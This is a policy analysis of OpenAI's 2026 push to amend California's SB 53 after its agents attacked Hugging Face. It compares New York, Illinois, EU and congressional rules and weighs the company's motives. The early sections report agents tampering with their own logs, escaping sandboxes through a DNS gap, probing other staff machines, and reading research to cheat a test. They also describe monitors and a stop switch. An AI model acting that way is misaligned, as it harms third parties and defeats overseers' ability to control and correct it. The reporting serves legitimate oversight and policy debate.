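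Strict isolation is no longer possible once employees use the model for their work. At this stage, OpenAI's models can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Limiting the model's credentials then matters much more. When OpenAI tested new safeguards on its long-running internal model, the model searched other machines under its user's account for a missing resource. It also tried to access other employees' machines without a good reason, but failed.

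Developers need logs and a way to stop a run at every stage, and the model must not be able to interfere with either. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions, but the company found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors and graders read.

### What OpenAI changed from August to November

OpenAI began tightening its security before it wrote to California. Right after the incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

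The incident was only one reason for the pause. On 7 August OpenAI had determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal rules on severe risks, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI therefore already had a rule about security before release, but only for models at the highest level of danger. In the August post, OpenAI said that Astra might have reached that level, but did not say the same of the models that had attacked Hugging Face.

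eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its whole safety rulebook. OpenAI itself wrote more mildly that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and release. On 28 September it went further in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described that as an aspiration.

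By then the new defences had already failed once. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a gap in the training environment's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing a run in the most serious cases. Either this alert was not classed as that serious or staff missed the target. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

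On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without live internet access. It cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). In late August, it had still let some research jobs fetch live web pages, case by case. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new training environment. The findings listed in its *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI's agents had done all three in July, so finding the remaining gaps in a deliberate test was useful.

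OpenAI announced a central stop switch in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitor or a member of staff marks a job to be stopped.
2. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
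3. If it does not, the software refuses. The check can lag by up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions for a short time.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from frontier research jobs. The switch works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment.

The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, not from the start of the misconduct. In September, most of the delay came from deciding whether to stop, so a faster switch would have saved very little time. A more important change is that OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

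OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, put these measures into one scheme. OpenAI reviews a model and its safeguards before moving it from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It also cited scale as a reason for strict controls, noting that it had once set 10,000 agents to work together on a mathematics problem. The ban on live internet access applies to training, and the company still connects models to the internet when staff start using them outside the isolated environment.

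### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give a sum, but it estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That figure varies a lot between jobs and does not include the cost of isolation or delays.

The delays were probably a greater burden. Besides the two-week pause and the 11 days from 20 September, a significant number of Astra jobs were still delayed in mid-August because OpenAI had not yet moved them to more secure systems. The company also moved staff from other work to security and safety.

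Weak security also cost OpenAI money. After the July attack, the company had to rebuild a computer cluster, a database and its storage systems, and it stopped using the research model it had trained. Smaller developers might find the new safeguards harder to afford, although SB 53's framework duties apply only to large developers.

### How much was OpenAI already doing?

| Protection | Around 21 August | By late November |
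|---|---|---|
| Internet access in frontier training | Restricted, with some live access case by case | No live access |
| Isolation of untrusted code | Required, but many jobs not yet moved to the new systems | Sandbox, virtual machine and network boundary in layers |
| Credentials | Shared Artifactory credentials removed, standing privileges reduced | No further change announced in the November scheme |
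| Attacks on its own defences | Early tests, automation in development | Continuous tests by its strongest models |
| Stopping a run | Staff expected to pause serious cases, central tool in development | Output halted within 35 seconds of an order |
| Review before the next stage | Framework under revision | Required |

When OpenAI asked California to require stronger security, it had adopted most of the principles but was still putting them into practice. By late November it had gone well beyond its one-sentence request, and an amendment based on that sentence would probably have required little new from OpenAI.

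A legal duty would still make a difference, because OpenAI can reverse a voluntary policy when a competitor gets ahead or the delays become too costly. California can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but not simply for abandoning a practice it described in a blog post. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance, while its separate Preparedness Framework can include practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". SB 53's ban on misleading statements would prohibit OpenAI from claiming that an abandoned safeguard was still in place, at least where catastrophic risk was concerned.

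### Could California write a standard into law?

Promises about security are already common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published safety policies, which typically include measures to protect information. SB 53 leaves each company to choose its own promises, and ARI objected that the law "lacks standards". With a standard, an inspector could check every company against the same minimum before anything went wrong.

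Several published standards exist, but none would be adequate if California simply copied it into SB 53. In 2024, the research institute RAND proposed five security levels, which range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states' most important operations. The levels are specific, and a law could cite one, but RAND designed them to prevent the theft of model weights. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risk, but a company could meet it with a weak network design.

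The US standards agency NIST has a more practical catalogue, SP 800-53, with low, moderate and high sets of controls. It covers permissions, network boundaries and logs in detail, and federal agencies already have to use it. But it lets each organisation choose many of the values. NIST also wrote it for ordinary information systems, not for a laboratory whose own model may be the attacker. California could use it as a base and add rules for models in training.

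Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. If California had copied OpenAI's practices into law in August, it would have allowed the live web access that OpenAI gave up two months later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early on AI can lock in ineffective policies. A very detailed public standard might also help a model escape. OpenAI's agents read the research paper on their test to work out how to cheat, and they could read a description of their containment too.

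Legislators could avoid some of these problems by specifying the required result and letting the company choose the method. The law could require developers to prevent models in training from reaching outside systems, to be able to stop any run within a set time, and to test both safeguards regularly by having capable models attack them. SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024, took a similar approach in its shutdown requirement. OpenAI built its own central shutdown switch in 2026.

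Someone would have to judge whether a company had achieved the required security. An early version of SB 1047 gave that kind of oversight to a new Frontier Model Division in state government, according to the California State Assembly. SB 53 did not create such a body, and Cal OES has no duty to inspect a developer's security.

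## Do other laws reach models that have not been released?

OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so laws that begin to apply at release would not have covered it. New York, Illinois and the European Union have rules that, at least on paper, apply before release. If those rules had been in force in July 2026 and had applied to OpenAI, the company would probably not have had to report the attack under either state's law, but it might have had to report part of it under the EU's rules.

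The two state laws treat unreleased models the same way California's does because they copy it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring both. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on frontier AI rules under which companies adopt and publish safety frameworks. Copying spares companies the patchwork of rules they complained about, but it also carries any gap in the first law into later ones.

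### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, in nearly the same words. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore raise the same doubts about whether it fits the one involving deception, and it would fit none of the other three.

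The amendments kept the bill's 72-hour reporting deadline, which is much shorter than California's but applies only to incidents the law covers. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. Like SB 1047, it covered autonomous conduct that no user had requested, even when no one was injured, if the conduct was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced that definition with California's, bringing the law closer to SB 53, as OpenAI had urged.

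New York does not require monitoring or set a minimum level of security. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten matters as in California. It must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state, but unlike in California, the state must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one.

New York could go further than California in one respect without a new law. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could perhaps use this power to ask for reports of break-ins that hurt nobody. A developer might object that the legislature had already defined which incidents count.

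The Act is also limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State, whereas SB 53 has no express geographical limit, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. The limit hardly matters for a model on public sale. But an unreleased model has no customers in New York, so the Act might not apply if the developer did all its training and testing elsewhere.

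The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties don't start until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

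The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, repeats the four categories of incident and New York's maximum penalties. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Because the Attorney General enforces the law, this is an improvement on California, where reports go only to Cal OES. But the Illinois text would not have given OpenAI a clearer duty to report.

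Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first such state requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. The Senate's text gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

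The audit makes a company's promises more reliable, but the company still chooses what to promise. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI ran some tests without monitors, but could have reported a deviation only if OpenAI had promised in its framework to monitor those tests.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a wider definition of an incident and much larger fines than SB 53, but it applies mainly to models on the European market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service.

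The strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from the model's development;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity;
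- report serious incidents "without undue delay".

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident can qualify even if nobody is injured and property damage is below $1 billion.

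The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other kinds of harm. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and cases where a model copies out its own weights. The attack on Hugging Face fits this category much better than it fits anything in SB 53.

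A version of GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers. If Europeans could use it, the Act probably required OpenAI to report that model's part in the attack. The internal research model probably fell outside the Act because it was not on the market and was never going to be. But a report on GPT-5.6 Sol might have revealed the internal model's part too, since OpenAI could hardly have described what the GPT-5.6 Sol agents did without mentioning the internal model.

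The rules are clearer for a model that a company does intend to sell. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and signatories of the Code agree to assess its risks and secure it from then on. The Code's security measures also cover models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. But the Code has no rule as specific as OpenAI's proposal on monitoring models in training for attacks on third parties.

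These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, about three weeks after the attack, the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $2 billion in revenue could owe up to $60 million, while California's maximum for a violation is $1 million.

### Three proposals in Congress

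As of early December 2026, Congress had three main frontier AI proposals before it and had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California could still adopt OpenAI's amendments if Congress passed one of the proposals.

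The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. One aim was to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, contained a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Such a clause would have applied to the kind of rule OpenAI asked California for in August, since both amendments concern development.

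Representative Lori Trahan now leads a revised FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's formal support. It is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to evaluate models. Like SB 53, it would leave much to the companies.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would mainly create a licensing system, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations would do the checks. Approval at that point would come too late to stop a model from attacking someone during a test, and a developer would not need it for a research model it did not plan to release. Licensing could still influence earlier stages if the regulator asked how a company had trained and tested its model.

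The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, reaches furthest into development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. That rule could have covered OpenAI's research model, which a few of its staff used. On-site evaluators would also have had a better chance of hearing about the message boards in June, although their job would be to test models, not to oversee the company's own tests.

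The draft would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and require meaningful human oversight of development. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face attack. Liability would give developers a financial reason to monitor their tests even if the law did not require it.

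Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but see timing as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting development or release would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

### Voluntary access before release

The federal government already sees some models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving it access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, and OpenAI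 limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's title calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

Early access of this kind depends on a planned release date, so it would not have covered OpenAI's research model. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities is also a different task from finding out what its developer's agents have done recently. A voluntary framework does not change state law.

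A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors might review models before release, depending on what they are allowed to examine.

In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary arrangements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losses of control involving unreleased models. They wanted mandatory independent audits, models to be examined before both internal and external deployment, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

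### Computer crime and data breaches

Older laws don't depend on whether a model has been released. It is illegal for a person to break into a company's servers at any stage of an AI project. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, to imagine that a foreign state had attacked Hugging Face in the same way. He said people would probably call it cyber-espionage, and that it would likely be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law.

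The Act is hard to apply here because its central offences require someone to access a computer intentionally or knowingly without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face. A company can be guilty of a crime through the acts and intentions of its employees, but a model is not an employee, and the law does not treat it as a person. Prosecutors might point out that OpenAI's staff let the test continue even though they knew in June that agents had taken over an internal system. That is evidence of carelessness, perhaps serious carelessness, but the Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage only if they gained unauthorised access on purpose.

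A civil claim for negligence would be easier to make, because Hugging Face would not need to prove that anyone intended the attack. Since January 2026, California law has also barred developers from defending a civil case by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a victim has to work out whom to sue before it can start a lawsuit. Hugging Face did not know this at first.

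Data breach laws require the company that holds the data to disclose a breach promptly. In California, a business must notify residents within 30 days of discovering that an unauthorised person has acquired certain unencrypted personal information, such as Social Security numbers or account passwords. This duty could have applied to Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, but would not have applied to OpenAI, whose agents took the data. Private code and research datasets would not normally count as personal information anyway.

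Breach laws also depend on the victim noticing the breach, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. KQED contrasted California's breach law with the lack of any comparable duty for AI developers to tell the public when a model escapes.

### SB 53 beside its possible replacement

OpenAI's amendments would make SB 53 stricter on models in development than the New York and Illinois laws, but would not by themselves make it stricter on reporting. The second column assumes California adopts what OpenAI asked for in August and changes nothing else.

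| | SB 53 now | SB 53 with OpenAI's amendments | New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the Hugging Face attack? | Probably not | Only if legislators tie monitoring to reporting | Probably not | Probably, for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Deadline for incidents that count | 15 days | No change requested | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Monitoring in training and evaluation | Whatever the company promises | Required, for possible attacks on third parties | Whatever the company promises; Illinois adds audits from 2028 | No equally specific rule |
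| Security before release | Company describes how it protects weights | Stronger, to stop models getting around internal controls | Company describes how it protects weights | Adequate protection, for models headed to market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | No change requested | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

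## Why did OpenAI change its position?

OpenAI changed its position in two steps, probably for different reasons. In the months after Newsom signed SB 53, before the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped arguing that California should defer to federal agreements and began urging other states to copy the law. In August 2026, after the incident, it asked California to strengthen the law.

### From the signing to the August post

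Lehane was at first unenthusiastic about the signing. He said that "fragmented state-by-state approaches create friction, duplication, and missed opportunities", and cited railroads, aviation and the internet as cases where national rules had worked better.

By December 2025, OpenAI was asking New York to align its bill with SB 53. But it still opposed other kinds of AI regulation in California. That month its copyright counsel, Mark Gray, urged legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether a model's training data included their works, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

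OpenAI backed the laws that New York and later Illinois passed, even though both have stronger requirements than California's, according to The Next Web. Gizmodo, drawing on a Politico report, described OpenAI's state-by-state lobbying effort, which Lehane called "reverse federalism".

On 15 July, Lehane (2026) explained the policy in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wanted every state's law to require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. California's legislators had removed audits from SB 53, so OpenAI was already asking for more on audits than the law required.

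OpenAI did not yet know that its own models had just attacked Hugging Face, although some of its staff knew that agents had been getting around their restrictions. Nothing public shows whether Lehane knew.

At the Assembly hearing on 10 August, John Lindsay of OpenAI testified that governments "should establish clear and enforceable requirements" for developers of the most capable models. He listed safety frameworks, risk assessments, evaluations before deployment, security for model weights, incident reports and whistleblower protection. SB 53 already covered most of these in some form.

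Lindsay did not ask for any change to the law, even when Assemblymember Jeff Gonzalez asked the companies what they needed from him as a legislator. Lindsay described OpenAI's partnerships and later said the company needed legislators to "continue to ask us to these discussions", according to a CalMatters transcript that credits these answers to the wrong person. Lindsay works on security and had told the committees that he was not a policy expert, so he may not have known what his colleagues were planning. OpenAI published its request eleven days later.

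### What changed and what did not

Engadget called the August post a "surprising 180", and OpenAI did reverse its position on one important issue, binding state requirements for AI developers. In 2025, Lehane wanted California to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed a suitable federal or European agreement. A year later, OpenAI supported binding state requirements and wanted California to add to them.

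OpenAI still preferred a single national standard. In July, Lehane wrote that the United States "would be best served by a national framework", and in August he told the Guardian that he expected Congress to act early in 2027. But he now wanted stricter federal rules. In the same interview, which The Next Web summarised, he called for mandatory safety standards and a built-in way to pause development.

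He also still wanted to limit what states do. In the July article, he warned against "mission creep", meaning states managing major national security risks or carrying out highly technical reviews. The August request is compatible with this as long as California only requires companies to monitor their models, but would be harder to reconcile if state officials had to judge whether the monitors worked.

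OpenAI has since overstated its past support for SB 53. In September, Lehane wrote that the company "has supported" the law, but according to The Next Web, it did so only after Newsom had signed it.

### Reverse federalism and the patchwork

OpenAI's August post defined reverse federalism as states moving "in a compatible direction around core protections" while Congress debates, with those protections later becoming the basis of a national standard (quoted in Willing, 2026, *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*). In July, Lehane had described states passing laws that mirror one another and become a national standard in practice, which Congress can then adopt more easily because large states already follow it.

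Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". He has a point, since Congress has often borrowed from state laws. But the traditional argument for letting states go first is that they can try different approaches and learn from the results, while OpenAI wants them to take roughly the same approach, at least on frontier safety.

Reverse federalism is fairly consistent with OpenAI's 2025 argument against a patchwork of state laws. Lehane objected then to states adopting inconsistent rules, and reverse federalism is a way to make the rules consistent without waiting for Congress. But OpenAI can't easily maintain the other half of its 2025 argument, that a voluntary agreement with a federal agency should be enough to satisfy California.

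Critics have also questioned whether a patchwork of state laws is as harmful as OpenAI suggests. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argued that the complaint "rings hollow" because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs manage to comply with local rules. But federal standards cover much of what those industries do, and for car safety they override conflicting state standards. AI developers have no such federal law, which weakens the comparison.

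Asking states to match one another can weaken laws as well as strengthen them. New York replaced its broad definition of a safety incident with California's narrower one, as OpenAI had urged. Gizmodo described OpenAI's strategy as an attempt to make state rules as favourable to the company as possible. Illinois is a counterexample, because OpenAI supported its law, which includes audits.

The August amendments would make California's law different from the other two, at least for a while. OpenAI anticipated this objection in the post, writing that "harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place". A desire for uniformity alone therefore doesn't explain why it asked for the amendments.

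### Did OpenAI learn from the incident?

OpenAI says recent incidents showed that the law needed updating. The two amendments it requested support this explanation, because they match two failures behind the attack, the missing monitors and the weak internal controls. Monitoring was also new to OpenAI's policy proposals. In July, Lehane asked for "strong security standards" in federal law but did not mention monitoring models during training.

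OpenAI was also changing its own practices in ways that disrupted its work considerably. Three days before the post, it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training, which Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, along with the company's new security protocols. OpenAI could have sought good publicity with less disruption, which suggests that publicity was not its only motive.

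Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents by then, so OpenAI had reason to think that the problem went beyond its own laboratory. It could have responded to its own mistake by monitoring its models voluntarily, but a law would require other developers to monitor theirs too.

Pranav Dixit of Business Insider took a more cynical view of OpenAI's conduct that month. In his view, the company could tell the world that its unreleased models were frighteningly good at hacking, then take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI may well have benefited in this way, but the attack was real, and disclosing it also exposed serious failures in the company's security.

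### Had Congress left OpenAI with no better option?

OpenAI said it was working through the states because there was no federal law. In 2025, the company could still hope that Congress would replace or block state rules, but those hopes had faded by the end of the year. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, Republican leaders tried to put a ten-year ban into the annual defence bill and failed again, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. President Trump then drafted an executive order to cut funding to states with laws like SB 53, but such an order would pressure states without creating a national safety standard.

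Meanwhile, SB 53 was about to take effect. Since OpenAI would have to comply with California's law anyway, it made commercial sense to want other states to copy it. This explains the first step in OpenAI's change of position very well, including its timing.

The lack of a federal frontier safety law only partly explains OpenAI's August request. It made California the obvious place to ask, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted new duties or why it chose these two. Congress had not passed such a law in 2025 either, when OpenAI was asking California to accept voluntary commitments instead.

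### Did it want to repair its standing?

The post could also help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it favours safe development, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote. The company was under government scrutiny. Members of Congress demanded records about the attack, mostly without success, and by early September California's attorney general had announced an investigation, Mission Local reported.

OpenAI had been working on its public image well before July. In January, Lehane published an "AI populist" agenda that described AI as "a basic right", according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. Asking for regulation also carried little risk. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it might be too late for the changes to pass that year, so the company could gain goodwill in August and, at worst, face the new duties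 a year later.

The request did carry some political risk. OpenAI has now publicly called for rules on models in development, and legislators can quote the post if the company later opposes stronger ones.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026) offered a related theory in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*. They suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they are spending so heavily, not because of safety. Even if this explains support for a slowdown, it doesn't explain support for the California amendments, because monitoring and stronger security would add to OpenAI's costs without slowing its spending on new models.

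### Were amendments coming anyway?

By 21 August, press reports and calls for mandatory disclosure had made the weakness in SB 53 widely known. In a background paper published before the hearing on 10 August, the California State Assembly cited the attack and asked how the state should evaluate and govern frontier AI. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could find out, and Cal OES said it was reconsidering the reporting thresholds.

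Bauer-Kahan also raised liability, which could cost OpenAI far more than monitoring. She pointed out that a person who carries out a cyberattack commits a crime and can owe damages, and asked who should be liable when a model does it without a human. OpenAI's two amendments cover neither liability nor the audits that the company had praised in Illinois a month earlier. If the Legislature was going to reopen the law, OpenAI had good reason to propose narrow changes first.

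Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which advocates for AI regulation, sees this as a general strategy. She said in the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that public fear of AI has made it impossible for companies to oppose every rule, so the next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". Willing also read the post partly as an attempt to influence a future national framework.

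This explanation assumes more legislative momentum than the hearing showed. Bauer-Kahan asked the companies for advice but did not propose a specific amendment. Wanting to shape a law is also compatible with sincerely supporting it, since companies try to get an acceptable version even of laws they favor.

### Would the rules hurt smaller rivals?

Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez the best-known version of the commercial argument. He said OpenAI's amendments would push costs onto "independent model developers, smaller upstarts", which would need more safety staff, monitoring technology, internal policies and review committees. OpenAI could absorb these costs, but its newer competitors might not be able to, so the rules could become a "moat" around the established companies. Kimura's warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest because AI Squared specialises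 in systems for controlling AI and might gain customers from a monitoring law.

Others have suspected the same of the industry. When Axios wrote in December that Anthropic and OpenAI were "begging" for limits, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that they wanted to "block new competitors". In its 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI itself had warned that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the costs of regulation.

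SB 53's thresholds weaken the argument as it applies to most small companies. Nearly every AI start-up, including those that build products on other companies' models, falls below the computing threshold and has no duties under the law's frontier rules. A company above both the computing and revenue thresholds competes directly with OpenAI and already has, or can afford, large safety and security teams.

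Kimura's argument is stronger for companies above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold. OpenAI asked for monitoring of "frontier models" and did not say whether smaller frontier developers would be exempt, so a start-up with very little revenue might have to monitor a huge training run. But it would have raised enough money to pay for that run, and the cost of monitoring depends partly on how much computing the model uses. The fixed costs Kimura listed, such as staff and committees, would still take up a larger share of the start-up's budget than of OpenAI's.

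The law would also protect established developers from more competitors if more companies crossed the threshold, which could happen as computing power gets cheaper or if legislators lower the limit. Kimura's own argument depends on the rules eventually applying to more companies. However, Anthropic's Kyla Guru, not OpenAI, asked the Assembly whether the threshold should come down. Lehane wrote in September that frontier rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should not cover start-ups.

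A more plausible commercial motive is that a law would make OpenAI's largest rivals, Google, Meta and xAI, pay for monitoring and isolation, as OpenAI had already started doing. Anthropic had made a similar argument openly when it endorsed SB 53. Such a law would benefit OpenAI, but also the public if the safeguards work. Kimura reached a similar conclusion about his own argument. He thought the rules might give OpenAI an advantage and also be necessary, and that "both of those statements can exist at the same time".

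### Which explanations can the public record separate?

The incident cannot explain OpenAI's general support for state laws, since the company was urging states to copy SB 53 months before it happened. The failure of federal legislation explains that support much better. The thresholds make it unlikely that OpenAI's main aim was to burden small companies, at least under the law as it stands.

OpenAI's reasons for asking for more in August are much harder to establish. It may have learned from the attack, wanted to repair its reputation, or wanted to get ahead of the Legislature, and any of these could have led it to publish a similar post at about the same time. The most likely explanation is a mixture, in which the attack shaped what the amendments covered and political pressure affected when OpenAI asked for them and how narrowly it wrote them. OpenAI's private messages to legislators could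 clarify its motives, especially if they showed whether it lobbied for the amendments or only announced them.

### Critics, allies and campaign money

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now leads an institute that works on verification, criticized companies that ask for rules after fighting them. "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," he wrote in the Guardian, as quoted by The Next Web. He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had pushed to overturn most state AI laws.

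Campaign spending strengthens his criticism. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political action committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The committee favours a national framework over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations do not establish OpenAI's position, but they helped pay for a campaign against the author of a law that the company later presented as a model for other states.

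Other people at OpenAI have supported the other side. Mission Local reported that Wiener's campaign for Congress benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees' donations are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI wants.

Wiener did not publicly welcome the request at first, and neither his spokesperson nor Newsom's office answered Politico's questions about it. In September, Wiener told Mission Local that he and his allies had been called "doomers" for their warnings, and that "it turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong". That month, he joined Bores and Illinois legislator Daniel Didech in calling on AI companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

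Among safety groups, Encode gave the most detailed response. Calvin welcomed the request but found OpenAI's line about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved while the bill was before the Legislature.

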